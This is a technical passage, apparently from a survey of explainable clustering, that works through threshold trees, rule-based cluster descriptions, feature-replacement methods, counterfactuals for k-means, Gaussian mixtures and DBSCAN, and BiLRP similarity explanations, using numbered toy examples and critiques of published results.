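H(k − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1), which grows like ln k. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) gives both of the best upper bounds and the k-medians lower bound. With ten clusters, the k-medians factor is at most 3.83.

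Their k-medians result concerns a simple algorithm that repeatedly chooses a cut uniformly at random from all those that separate some of the remaining centres. To see where the sum comes from, suppose a point is at the origin, its own centre is at distance 1, and the other k − 1 centres are at a large distance D, each on a separate axis. The chance that a cut separates the point from a given centre is proportional to that centre's distance, so the first cut separates the point from its own centre with a probability of about 1/((k − 1)·D). If that happens, the point ends up at distance D, so the first cut adds about 1/(k − 1) to the expected distance. Otherwise the cut removes one of the distant centres, and the next cut adds about 1/(k − 2), and so on down to 1. Adding the original distance of 1 gives 1 + H(k − 1). Several research groups had found a proof for centres on separate axes. Gupta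 and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse, which is harder because one cut can then remove several centres at once.

The same calculation shows why k-means is harder. With squared distances, the first cut adds D²/((k − 1)·D) = D/(k − 1), which grows without limit as D grows, so the k-means algorithms can't choose cuts uniformly.

These guarantees limit the average cost, but they don't ensure that a particular point stays in its cluster. In the running example, the cuts that separate centroids cover a range of 4 on feature 1 and 10 on feature 2. A random tree puts x in C whenever the cut on feature 2 falls below 4, which happens 40% of the time. The expected sum of absolute differences for x is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 instead of 4, well within the k-medians limit of 2.5 times for three clusters. But a method that puts x in C in two runs out of five is useless to somebody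 who wants to know why x is in A.

Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I*, reports that an AI research agent proved that a deterministic algorithm can replace the randomized one and still achieve the k-medians factor, at least for small problems where either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed.

### Why the price is usually low

Real data rarely come close to these limits. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) notes that experiments found a price of explainability close to 1 on several real datasets, and derives data-dependent guarantees to explain why.

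A threshold tree can have a much higher clustering cost than the original clustering even when the clusters are well separated. The construction for the first lower bound places k centres at random corners of a d-dimensional cube and surrounds each with d points, one per feature, at a distance of 1. Two centres typically differ on half of the features, so the clusters are far apart. But any cut on a feature separates each centre still in that part of the tree from one of its points, and each separated point then adds about d/2 to the cost. Since the tree has at least log₂ k levels, the total cost is about ½ log₂ k times the original. A short path works well when a few features are enough to tell the clusters apart, but here every feature matters equally.

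Allowing more than k leaves also reduces the loss in clustering quality. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) reports that this improves practical results and worst-case bounds. In the running example, two extra cuts could return (4, 5.5) to B by sending points with feature 2 between 5 and 5.6 to B if feature 1 is above 3.5 and to C otherwise. But B and C would then each have two separate descriptions. Some extended trees can match any k-means clustering exactly, although *SpEx* (2025) argues that this makes the clusters harder to explain.

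### Leaving out a few awkward points

In *How to find a good explanation for clustering?*, Bandyapadhyay, Fomin and colleagues (2023) keep the original clusters and look for the smallest set of points to remove so that a threshold tree exactly reproduces the clusters of the remaining points. The number of points removed measures how hard the clustering is to explain.

Suppose we add two points to the six, (0, 5.5) and (6, 8), and k-means puts both in C. The members of C now surround the only member of B, (5, 6), on both features, so no tree can separate the two clusters without an error. Removing any one of (5, 6), (0, 5.5) or (6, 8) fixes this. The remaining seven points then get a correct explanation, and the removed point gets none. Which point is removed depends on the algorithm, since all three choices remove the same number of points.

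A program can quickly check whether a threshold tree can explain a clustering with no points removed. Finding the smallest set of points to remove so that a tree can explain the rest is much harder. Bandyapadhyay and colleagues give a fast algorithm that, for k clusters, removes at most k − 1 times as many points as necessary, so with three clusters it might remove two points where one would do. The running time of their exact algorithm grows exponentially with the number of features.

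They also show how to find the threshold tree with the lowest clustering objective in polynomial time when k or the number of features is fixed. This result and the bound of Gupta and colleagues together imply Kulkarni's deterministic result, because the best tree's objective is no higher than the average over random trees.

This approach suits an analyst who wants a short description of most of the data. It is less suitable for the person with the rejected insurance claim, whose claim may be one of the points left out.

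### Trees for uncertain assignments

A tree can also represent points that don't clearly belong to one cluster. For each point, evidential clustering divides a total weight of 1, called mass, among single clusters and sets of clusters. Suppose the point (0, 4.9), just on A's side of the border with C, has a mass of 0.5 on {A}, 0.4 on {A, C} and 0.1 on {C}. The 0.4 is the mass for the point belonging to A or C when the data don't show which. The belief in A is 0.5, the mass that definitely supports A. The plausibility of A is 0.9, the total mass compatible with A. A soft assignment would have to divide the 0.4 between the two clusters.

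*Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2025) builds trees whose leaves can be sets of clusters such as {A, C}. For a point that belongs to A, the imprecise answer "A or C" is then a less serious error than the wrong answer "C". The user assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each combination of answer and truth, and the penalty for an answer is 1 minus its utility. If "A or C" has a utility of 0.7 when the truth is A, its penalty is 0.3, while the penalty for "C" is 1. The paper's algorithm, Iterative Evidential Mistake Minimization, works like IMM but minimises a penalty based on these utilities instead of the number of mistakes.

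On synthetic and real data, the explanations were satisfactory up to 93% of the time. This figure depends on the utilities, whose definition allows a value of 1 for any answer that includes the true cluster. With that choice, a tree that always answers "A, B or C" would score 100% without explaining anything. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing the utilities and the share of points that get a single cluster as their answer.

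### Cluster-Explorer's search for short rules

Threshold trees describe all the clusters together, and most of the algorithms for building them need centroids. Cluster-Explorer, a system by Ofek and Somech (2025), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, describes each cluster separately and needs only the data and the labels. It can therefore explain the output of any clustering algorithm, including one that ran on principal components. A rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "age between 16 and 35 and education level between 4 and 13", and three measures determine its quality:

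- Coverage is the share of the cluster's points that satisfy the rule.
- Separation error is the share of the points satisfying the rule that belong to other clusters.
- Conciseness is 1 divided by the number of conditions.

The system first generates possible conditions from the data. It divides each numerical feature into intervals in several ways, such as equal widths or decision-tree splits. For categorical features, it adds negative conditions such as "relationship is not husband". It then uses frequent-itemset mining to find combinations of conditions that many points in a cluster satisfy. Because a useful rule is short and covers most of the cluster, the search can discard rare combinations early. Finally, the system removes rules with a high separation error and keeps those that no other rule beats on all three measures.

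Ofek and Somech illustrate this with census records, which they grouped into three clusters by agglomerative clustering. They give three candidate rules for cluster 0.

| Rule | Coverage | Separation error | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 16–48, education 4–13, not a husband | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Age 16–35, education 4–13 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Age 16–53, education 4–14, 10–72 working hours | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

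The rule with working hours drops out because the two-condition rule covers more of the cluster, is shorter and has the same error. The other two rules remain because one covers more of the cluster and the other is shorter and slightly more accurate.

Cluster-Explorer was tested on 98 clusterings, produced from 19 datasets with 16 processing pipelines and five clustering algorithms. It was compared with four methods based on classifiers trained on the cluster labels. Some of these combine explanations of single points into a description of the cluster, and others extract rules from ensembles of models. Cluster-Explorer produced better rules and ran faster than all four. Limiting its search to the features that were important in decision trees made it 14.4 times faster on average, with almost no loss of quality.

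The benchmark favours short rules because Ofek and Somech removed clusterings with poor silhouette scores, leaving better-separated clusters that are easier to describe. The quality measures only count points and conditions, so they don't measure whether a rule helps anyone understand a cluster.

### What the rule for a cluster says about one point

In the census example, a 41-year-old unmarried woman is in cluster 0, but the two-condition rule stops at age 35, so it doesn't cover her. The longer rule does, but it also covers a 45-year-old wife in cluster 1 and a 46-year-old wife in cluster 2. Saying that the 41-year-old is under 49, has a middling education and isn't a husband therefore doesn't explain why she is in a different cluster from the other two women.

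Favouring short rules can also remove a condition that matters. In the running example of six points, the single condition "feature 2 is at most 4" covers all four members of A and no other points. Like the single-split tree in the previous section, this rule leaves out feature 1, and here the omission improves its score.

A threshold tree is better in this respect, since the path to a leaf has to rule out every other cluster. Lopes de Souza and colleagues show that if a tree reproduces the clustering, the conditions on a path are a sufficient reason for the label, meaning that any point that meets them gets the same label. A path can be a sufficient reason at one leaf but not at another. Every point with feature 1 below 2 and feature 2 below 5 is in A under k-means, so the path for x also explains its k-means assignment. "Feature 2 is above 5" is not a sufficient reason for C, because (4,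 5.5) meets this condition but k-means does not assign it to C.

A single accuracy figure for the whole tree hides this difference. The tree with the cut at 5 gives five of the six points their k-means label, an accuracy of 83%, but only one of the two points in its leaf for C, (0, 9) and (5, 6), belongs there. Němeček, Pevný and Marecek make this point about supervised trees in *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*. Leaves with low accuracy give less useful explanations to the people classified by them, so they train a shallow tree to minimize the error of its worst leaf. An analyst explaining clusters could at least report the leaf's accuracy next to each explanation.

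All the points in a leaf also get the same explanation, however close they are to leaving it. The path for (1.9, 4.9) is identical to the path for x, although the k-means margin of A over the nearest competing cluster is 16 for x and 0.8 for (1.9, 4.9). Reporting the distance to each threshold would help by showing that x is 2 units below the threshold on feature 1 and 1 unit below the one on feature 2, while (1.9, 4.9) is 0.1 below both. These distances are reliable for A, whose borders are horizontal and vertical. They can mislead near the slanted border. For example, the point (4, 5.5) is half a unit inside the tree's region for C but belongs to B under k-means.

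## Changing a point's features until its cluster changes

The distance from x to a tree's thresholds shows what change in its features would send it down a different path. For example, if feature 2 of x rises by more than 1, the path leads to C. Other methods use the clustering directly instead of a tree. They alter the features of one point, find the cluster that the altered point falls into, and explain the original assignment by which changes moved the point to another cluster and which didn't.

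### Replacing one feature at a time

Local permutation percent change (L2PC), a method from 2021, measures how often a point changes cluster when one of its features takes another point's value. The program copies the point, replaces that feature's value, and assigns the copy to one of the existing clusters. It repeats this many times and reports the percentage of copies that end up in a different cluster.

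Suppose the replacement values for x = (0, 4) come from the three centroids.

| Values from | Feature 1 replaced | Cluster | Feature 2 replaced | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | (0, 4) | A | (0, 0) | A |
| B (4, 0) | (4, 4) | B | (0, 0) | A |
| C (0, 10) | (0, 4) | A | (0, 10) | C |

Replacing the value of either feature changes the assignment one time in three, so both features score 33%. The scores depend on where the replacement values come from. If they come from the other five points in the SPINEX example, replacing feature 1 changes the assignment once in five tries and replacing feature 2 changes it twice, so the scores are 20% and 40%.

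L2PC was tested with five clustering algorithms, on synthetic data and on brain scans of 151 people with schizophrenia and 160 controls. The features from the scans measured how strongly activity in different brain networks was linked. The results agreed with existing literature, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the scores are faithful to the clustering, since a score can match what doctors know about a disorder without reflecting how the algorithm formed the clusters.

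L2PC can also miss features that matter jointly. Suppose two centroids have ten features, all 0 in the first and all 4 in the second, and a point lies exactly on the first. Replacing one of the point's features with a 4 makes its squared distances to the centroids 16 and 144, so it stays in the first cluster. L2PC is therefore 0% for all ten features, although every one of them separates the clusters. The point would change cluster only if at least six features were replaced at once.

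A percentage also doesn't show where the assignment changes. In *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering*, Scholbeck, Funk and Casalicchio (2022) plot the assignment against the sorted replacement values and call the result an individual conditional expectation curve for clustering. As feature 1 varies, x is assigned to A up to 2 and to B beyond it. As feature 2 varies, x is assigned to A up to 5 and to C beyond it. If the algorithm gives soft assignments, there is one curve per cluster. With soft k-means and a stiffness of 0.1, the probability of A is 75% at x. It falls to 47% where feature 1 reaches 2 and A ties with B, and to 45% where feature 2 reaches 5 and A ties with C.

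One experiment used c-means, a soft version of k-means, to cluster simulated points with three features drawn from three normal distributions. As feature 1 changed, the individual curves for the third cluster moved a lot but in different directions, so their average hardly moved. The average could therefore suggest that the feature didn't matter there, which makes it the wrong curve to plot for a question about one point. Points that started in the same cluster had curves with similar shapes.

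### Reassigning the point or clustering afresh

Both methods reassign the changed point by keeping the clusters fixed and finding the one it now belongs to. The alternative is to put the changed point back into the data and run the clustering again.

Reassigning a changed point to the existing clusters can give a different result from rerunning the clustering. In the DBSCAN example of five points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a radius of 1 and a minimum of three points, the point at 6 is noise. If it moves to 4, reassignment still leaves it as noise, because the only core points are 1 and 2 and neither is within 1 of it. If DBSCAN runs again, the point at 3 becomes a core point because it now has three points within its radius (2, 3 and 4), and the cluster extends to 4.

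Scholbeck and colleagues show a larger version of the effect. They laid a grid of artificial points over data with three clusters. Assigning the grid points to the existing clusters preserved those clusters, but clustering the grid afresh produced clusters of a visibly different shape and size. They defend reassignment by arguing that changing one point in one or two features has a negligible effect on the clusters, and that clustering again takes far more computation and adds random variation from the starting values. This argument holds for k-means on a reasonably large dataset, where one point barely moves a centroid, but it is weaker for DBSCAN, where a single point can determine whether its neighbour is a core point.

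Researchers also checked whether reassignment finds the features that a new clustering would need. They shuffled each of the 30 features of 569 breast tissue samples, reassigned the samples, and ranked the features by how much the clusters changed. They then clustered the samples again using only a few features. Clusters based on all 30 features matched the cancer diagnosis for 92% of the samples, compared with 89% for the four highest-ranked features and 52% for the four lowest-ranked. The ranking was evidently useful, at least for this one dataset with two clusters.

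Reassigning the changed point to the existing clusters also suits the question of why x is in A, because that question takes the clusters as given. Clustering the data again instead tests how stable the clusters are.

### The smallest change under k-means

Replacement methods substitute new values for a point's features and record what happens to its cluster assignment. A counterfactual is the smallest change to those features that moves the point to another cluster. The idea comes from explaining classifiers, where the usual example is the smallest increase in income that would have got a rejected loan application accepted.

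For k-means, the answer follows from NEON's margin h(k), the squared distance from x to a competing centroid minus the squared distance to its own. The margin is a linear function of x, and it falls fastest when x moves parallel to the line from its own centroid to the competing one. Each unit of movement in that direction lowers it by 2‖μ(k) − μ(c)‖, where c is the point's own cluster and k the competing one. The boundary is where h(k) reaches 0, so its distance from x is

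h(k) / (2‖μ(k) − μ(c)‖).

| Competing cluster | h | Distance between centroids | Distance to boundary | Point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 16 | 4 | 16 / 8 = 2 | (2, 4) |
| C | 20 | 10 | 20 / 20 = 1 | (0, 5) |

The smallest change raises feature 2 by slightly more than 1 and puts the point in C. When feature 2 is exactly 5, the point is tied between A and C. Nearest-centroid analysis gave (16, 0), assigning all the credit to feature 1.

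Both answers are right, but to different questions. Feature 1 is what separates x from the runner-up, B, while feature 2 gives the smallest change that would move x to another cluster. B's centroid is nearer to x than C's, but C's is farther from A's, so each unit moved towards C reduces the margin by 20, compared with 8 for each unit towards B. Giving the smallest change for every competitor, here +2 on feature 1 for B and +1 on feature 2 for C, answers both questions.

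The cluster that the smallest change leads to still depends on the features' units. If every value of feature 2 doubles, including those of the centroids, both boundaries are 2 units away. If every value triples, the boundary with C is 3 units away and the smallest change leads to B.

### Features that cannot change

A counterfactual that requires a patient to be younger is of little use. Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering*, extend the formula in two ways. The user can lock features, and can set a plausibility factor ε that pushes the new point beyond the boundary into the target cluster. With L for the distance between the two centroids, and F for the same distance measured on the free features only, each free feature i changes by

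(h(k) + ε·L²) / (2F²) · (μᵢ(k) − μᵢ(c)).

With nothing locked and ε = 0, this is the projection onto the boundary. With ε = 1, the point lands level with the target centroid. For x and target C, ε = 0 gives (0, 5), ε = 0.2 gives (0, 6) and ε = 1 gives (0, 10). If feature 2 is locked, no counterfactual exists for target C, because the centroids of A and C differ only on that feature and F is therefore 0. The only way to leave A is then to raise feature 1 by 2, which leads to B.

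One of their examples uses 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. They took an image from a cluster of mostly zeros and computed its counterfactual in a cluster of mostly twos. At the boundary, where the change was smallest, the result was a blend of a zero and a two that hardly anybody would draw. It looked clearly like a two only at larger values of ε.

The method also handles Gaussian mixture clusters, which can differ in spread and size. The boundary between two clusters is then curved, and finding the counterfactual requires numerically solving an equation with one unknown. Depending on the two spreads, the equation may have one solution, several or none.

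Curved boundaries can produce odd counterfactuals. Suppose two equally common clusters lie on a line, a narrow one centred at 0 with standard deviation 1 and a broad one centred at 4 with standard deviation 3. Points between −2.67 and 1.67 are assigned to the narrow cluster, and all others to the broad one. For a point at −1, the smallest change that moves it into the broad cluster is a decrease to just below −2.67, away from that cluster's centre. This is correct, since a value of −3 is more likely under the broad distribution, but it would puzzle anyone who had seen only the two averages.

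Vardakas and colleagues used two synthetic datasets and three real ones and explained 50 points from each. They compared their formulas with two general counterfactual programs for classifiers, DiCE and a prototype-guided method, which they ran on classifiers with exactly the same boundary as the clustering. Their counterfactuals were the closest in every case, although on the simplest datasets the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each took under 0.001 seconds, while DiCE took between 0.04 and 0.71 seconds and the prototype-guided method about one to twelve minutes. An exact solution should do better than a general search on the distance it minimises, so the comparison mainly shows how much farther away the general programs' counterfactuals were, a gap that grew with the number of features.

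### Landing in the wrong cluster

The formula compares two clusters at a time, so it can fail when the user chooses the target cluster. For example, the point (0, 9) is in C, and a user might ask for a counterfactual in B. The nearest point on the boundary between B and C is about (1.66, 4.86). Its squared distance is 29.1 to both B and C but only 26.4 to A, so k-means puts it in A.

Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim (2026), in *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, measured how often the two-cluster formula moves a point into a third cluster instead of the target. They ran k-means 50 times on each of ten datasets and computed a counterfactual for each point and each of the other clusters, 26.3 million in all. The formula missed the target in 19.4% of cases. The failure rate was zero on the three datasets with two clusters, where there is no third cluster to land in, and highest,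 at 31.2%, on student records with five clusters. One diabetes dataset supplies almost all the counterfactuals, but weighting the datasets equally lowers the failure rate only to 16.7%.

These failures can occur only when the user picks the target cluster. The formula avoids them when finding the smallest change that moves a point out of its current cluster. Every other boundary is at least as far away as the nearest one, so the point can't cross another boundary first.

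Their own method, VoICE, finds the nearest point in the target cluster's Voronoi cell, the region closer to the target's centroid than to any other centroid. The cell has flat sides, so this is a standard optimisation problem with one solution. For (0, 9) and target B, the answer is the corner (2, 5), which is equally far from all three centroids. The squared length of the change rises only from 19.9 to 20. Across all the failures, the formula understated the size of the change needed by 15% on average.

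VoICE also works with feature-weighted k-means, which multiplies each squared difference by a weight for that feature. VoICE uses the same weights to measure the size of a change. Increasing a feature's weight has the same effect as scaling up its values. In the running example, the smallest change for x leads to C if feature 2's weight is less than four times feature 1's, and to B if it is more.

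Feature weights can also make a counterfactual uninformative. A weighting method that favours features with little variation inside the clusters put all the weight on one feature in three of the ten datasets. That feature was smoking for the heart-failure data and having had a stroke for the diabetes data. The heart-failure clustering therefore only separates smokers from non-smokers, and every counterfactual between its two clusters is a change of smoking status. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim treat these datasets as stress tests and keep them out of their main results. An analyst could detect the problem by calculating the effective number of features, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights when the weights add up to 1. It was 26.2 out of 30 for the breast cancer data and 1.0 for the heart-failure data.

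### Searching without a formula

For most other algorithms, no formula exists, so a program has to search for a suitable change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models* (Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) adapts BayCon, a search program for classifiers, to clustering. BayCon proposes candidate points, scores them, and uses the scores to decide where to look next. A candidate's score is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of features left unchanged, its similarity to the original point, and its success in reaching the target.

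For a classifier, the third number is 1 if the candidate has the target class and 0 if it doesn't. If the original point is far from the target cluster, every early candidate scores 0, so the number doesn't help guide the search. Spagnol and colleagues replaced it with soft scores that rise as a candidate approaches the target. For k-means, the score increases as the distance to the target centroid shrinks. For HDBSCAN, they used its membership probabilities. Their general version, which needs neither centroids nor membership probabilities, trains a classifier on 20% of each cluster's points, some typical and some atypical, and uses the probability that the classifier gives to the target cluster as the score.

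The search was run 30 times on each of six combinations of data and algorithm, three times for each of ten points, and the runs that found any counterfactual were counted.

| Data and algorithm | Yes-or-no score | Algorithm-specific score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, k-means | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Biodegradation, k-means | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wine, k-means | 77% | 100% | 90% |
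| Customers, HDBSCAN | 63% | 77% | 100% |
| Company churn, HDBSCAN | 57% | 80% | 67% |
| Wine, HDBSCAN | 93% | 97% | 100% |

Soft scores helped everywhere except on the biodegradation data, where the plain search already succeeded every time. They also usually saved time. On the customer data, the general score cut the average time to find the first counterfactual from 21 seconds to 4, though on the wine data with HDBSCAN the time doubled. The percentages in each row are based on only 30 runs, so a difference of 3 points represents a single run.

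For k-means, a search that fails in 10% of runs is hard to recommend when projecting the point onto the target's cell gives an exact answer. A failed search also doesn't mean no counterfactual exists. The search's one advantage over projection is that it changes few features. On the diabetes data, its counterfactuals changed about two of the eight features, leaving 76% to 78% unchanged. Spagnol and colleagues ran no user study, which they name as a limitation, so it remains unknown whether people find such explanations useful.

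### DBSCAN: neighbour counts and chains

DBSCAN provides no centroid or boundary formula, because a point's membership depends on other points as well as its own position. It depends on how many points surround its neighbours, since only core points can extend a cluster, and on the chain of core points that connects those neighbours to the rest of the cluster. In the five-point example, the point at 3 is in the cluster because the core point at 2 is within its radius, and 2 is a core point only because 3 counts towards its total.

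Matthews, Zimek and colleagues (2026), in *ExDBSCAN*, fix the clustering and add a rule for changed points: a point belongs to a cluster if it lies within the radius r of one of that cluster's core points. Border points don't count, since being near one doesn't connect a point to the cluster. Given a point p and a target cluster, the method works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of core points in the target cluster that lie within r of each other, and record their distance. The length of the shortest path through these connections measures how far apart two core points are inside the cluster.
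2. Choose the core point q that is nearest to p.
3. If the user wants several counterfactuals, add more core points one at a time. Each time, choose the one that keeps the sum of two terms as small as possible: the squared distances from p to the chosen core points, and 1 divided by the path length between each pair of them. The first term favours core points near p, and the second spreads them out.
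4. For each chosen q, move p straight towards it and stop at distance r. With d for the distance from p to q, the counterfactual is p + (d − r)/d · (q − p).

The path length in step 3 matters for clusters with unusual shapes. The two ends of a horseshoe-shaped cluster may be close in a straight line but far apart along the cluster, and points near the two ends differ enough that both are worth showing. Finding the best set of core points is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. Adding core points one at a time gave the best possible set in 87% of tests with four counterfactuals and 90% with ten, and was always within 5% of it.

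For the noise point at 6, the nearest core point is at 2, so the counterfactual is 3. This change of 3 units is the smallest possible under the fixed rule. If DBSCAN ran again, moving the point to 4 would be enough, because the moved point would make the point at 3 a core point.

The fixed rule can also hide a merger. Take two clusters at 0, 0.5, 1 and at 2.5, 3, 3.5, again with a radius of 1 and a minimum of three points. All six are core points. To put the point at 1 in the other cluster, ExDBSCAN moves it toward 2.5 and stops at 1.5. But 1.5 is also within 1 of the core point at 0.5, so by the same rule the point still belongs to its old cluster. If DBSCAN ran again, the point at 1.5 would have three points within its radius and would join the two clusters into one. Matthews and colleagues fixed the clustering partly to avoid such mergers, which would mean explaining a different clustering.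 That is reasonable, but their proof that every counterfactual changes cluster overlooks points that lie within the radius of core points in both clusters.

The method covers moves from noise to a cluster and between clusters, but not from a cluster to noise. It therefore can't give the smallest change that would turn a cluster member into an outlier, which people often want to know about a point on the edge of a cluster.

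### How ExDBSCAN did in tests

Matthews and colleagues compared ExDBSCAN with BayCon, DiCE and Growing Spheres, which samples points at growing distances until one has the target label. They used 30 tabular datasets and requested ten counterfactuals for each combination of point and target cluster. ExDBSCAN reached the target cluster every time, as its construction ensures, because the test applies the same fixed rule that the method uses to place the points. A version that picks core points at random also scored 100%.

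Among the rival methods, BayCon's success rate ranged from 0% to 93%, and DiCE, working directly on DBSCAN's labels, never exceeded 54%. Growing Spheres succeeded on two datasets and failed on the other 28. The paper describes the success rate as perfect for a variant of DiCE that worked on a classifier trained on the cluster labels, but its table shows 100% on 23 datasets, 0% on six and no result for one. General methods evidently do badly on DBSCAN without such a classifier and are unreliable with one.

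When DiCE with a classifier succeeded, its counterfactuals were usually farther from the original point than ExDBSCAN's. The average distance was 3.4 compared with 1.1 for ExDBSCAN on a breast cancer dataset, and 4.8 compared with 1.7 on the wine data. ExDBSCAN's way of selecting core points helped less consistently. Its counterfactuals were closer than those from random core points on 19 datasets and farther away on seven.

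The paper also reports much higher diversity for ExDBSCAN than for the other methods, but the scores are hard to interpret. It measures diversity as the determinant of a table of similarities between the ten counterfactuals, with ones on the diagonal. With ordinary distances this determinant can't exceed 1, and no other method's score did. ExDBSCAN scored up to 7.9, so its scores are probably not on the same scale as the others'.

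### Changes that nobody could make

The shortest path to another cluster usually changes every feature a little. VoICE's counterfactuals changed at least 99.4% of the features on average in each of its five main datasets, and ExDBSCAN's changed more than 90% on 22 of 30 datasets. An explanation that changes all 30 measurements of a tissue sample is exact but very hard to read.

VoICE therefore has a second mode, which unlocks the features one at a time, starting with the highest-weighted, until a counterfactual exists. On average it needed 3.9 of 30 features for the breast cancer data, 3.3 of 13 for the wines and 1.8 of 4 for the iris flowers. When Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim locked a random 75% of the features, a counterfactual still existed for 89% of the breast cancer cases but only 24% of the irises. Locking three of an iris's four features leaves only one to change, which often isn't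 enough to move the flower into the target cluster.

Realistic counterfactuals are harder to guarantee than short ones. VoICE keeps each feature between the lowest and highest values in the data, and shrinks the target region towards its centroid as far as it can without losing a real member. This rules out extreme values but not impossible combinations of values that are each within range, such as a pregnant man. ExDBSCAN places counterfactuals close to dense regions, but always on the outer edge, exactly DBSCAN's radius away from a core point. On six of the 30 datasets, its counterfactuals had an average outlier score above 1.5, the usual threshold for an outlier. The average on the iris data was 3.7.

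Replacement methods have the same weakness, because they insert a value from one point into another. Scholbeck and colleagues consider this acceptable for clustering, because there is no trained model that could perform badly far from its data, and unusual values help to map the boundaries. The k-means assignment rule does apply everywhere, but that doesn't mean a patient with such values could exist.

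Even a realistic counterfactual isn't advice. In the study of patients with an injured aorta, raising a patient's recorded blood pressure and lowering the recorded lactate would presumably move the patient from the "Shock" cluster to the "Stable" one. This describes which patients k-means groups together. No treatment changes two measurements while leaving the injury as it was. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim recommend reading such results as shifts to a different profile when the data come from a setting where nobody could intervene.

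Matthews and colleagues tried to exclude impossible changes in data on Californian housing blocks from the 1990 census. One block that DBSCAN had labelled as noise had 1,087 rooms, 370 bedrooms and a median house age of 52 years. The unconstrained method proposed a counterfactual with more rooms but fewer bedrooms. They therefore required rooms and bedrooms to rise or fall together, and allowed the median age to drop by at most two years. The constrained method returned a block with 2,779 rooms and 371 bedrooms, which they present as meeting both conditions. But its median house age is 17 years, a drop of 35 years. The population also fell from 3,337 to 351, and the block's location changed because they did not hold latitude and longitude fixed.

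## Explaining why a model finds two inputs similar: chest X-rays and factory images

A counterfactual for a block of houses changes the number of rooms, which anyone can understand, but images have no such features. As in deep clustering, programs usually compare images by their representations, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from them. A neighbour list for a chest X-ray would show five X-rays with similar representations, but a doctor couldn't tell from it whether the network had matched the lungs or the lettering in the corner.

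### Dividing a similarity among pairs of features

The usual measure of similarity is the dot product of the two inputs' representations, φ(x)·φ(x′). It is a sum of one term per dimension, but those dimensions mean nothing to a reader. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, which traces these terms back to the inputs and gives a score to each pair of features, one from each input.

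The simplest case is a linear network, φ(x) = Wx, where W is a table of weights. Multiplying out the dot product gives

φ(x)·φ(x′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) · xᵢ · x′ⱼ,

where Wᵢ is the column of W that holds feature i's weights. A pair of features counts for a lot if both values are large and the network uses the two features in the same way.

Suppose the first dimension of the representation is feature 1 plus feature 2, and the second is feature 2 alone. Then x = (0, 4) becomes (4, 4), the point (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), and their similarity is 4·2 + 4·1 = 12. BiLRP divides the 12 as follows:

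1. For each dimension, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to divide that dimension's value among the features of the first input.
2. It does the same for the second input.
3. For each pair of features, it multiplies the two shares and adds up the products over all dimensions.

| Dimension | Shares in x | Shares in (1, 1) | x's feature 2 with feature 1 | x's feature 2 with feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
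| Feature 1 + feature 2 | (0, 4) | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | | 4 | 8 |

Pairs that include x's feature 1 contribute nothing because its value is 0. A third of the similarity comes from pairing feature 2 of x with feature 1 of the other point, which a list with one number per feature cannot represent.

In a deep network, the LRP rule has a parameter γ that gives extra weight to positive connections, which reduces noise. With γ = 0, a pair's score is the product of the two feature values and the second derivative of the similarity with respect to them. The scores add up exactly to the similarity only if the network has no biases. BiLRP needs one backward pass per input for every dimension of the representation, so Eberle and colleagues first projected the activations of the image classifier VGG-16 onto 100 random directions.

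BiLRP was tested on a small network trained to count the matching digits in two random sequences of six. The right answer is known here, since a good explanation should link the digits that match. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 came closest, ahead of the version with γ = 0, which added spurious negative links. Two cruder baselines did much worse. The network had only two hidden layers before its output layer, so the test is weaker evidence of how well BiLRP explains the large networks that people use.

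When VGG-16 was used to compare photographs, the explanations were sometimes sensible. In one pair, the eyes of two birds supported the match. In another, the similarity came mainly from a small white calf, although both pictures contained a large animal. Eberle and colleagues also compared pairs of illustrations from old astronomy books that differed only by a rotation. VGG-16 gave these pairs high similarity scores, which suggested that it could recognise rotated patterns, but BiLRP attributed the similarity mostly to parts at the centre and the border that had not moved.

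They then compared two pages of numbers from the same books. VGG-16 partly matched the borders of the tables, while a network they had built to detect pairs of digits matched the digits. They argue that this single pair of pages was enough to show that the second network was better for this task. One pair can reveal that a network matched pages for a bad reason, but not how often the better network matches them for good reasons.

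### X-rays matched by their lettering

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's gestures. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for similar effects in networks trained without labels. Their preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The figures below come from the preprint.

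The researchers imitated the early pandemic, when few COVID-19 scans existed, by merging two collections of chest X-rays. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had 2,597 images from before the pandemic, all negative for COVID-19. The other, from GitHub, had 535 images from many sources, 342 of them positive. The researchers used PubMedCLIP to turn each image into a representation. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP, a network that learns by matching images with their captions, with further training on radiology images. A linear classifier then used these representations to separate positive images from negative ones.

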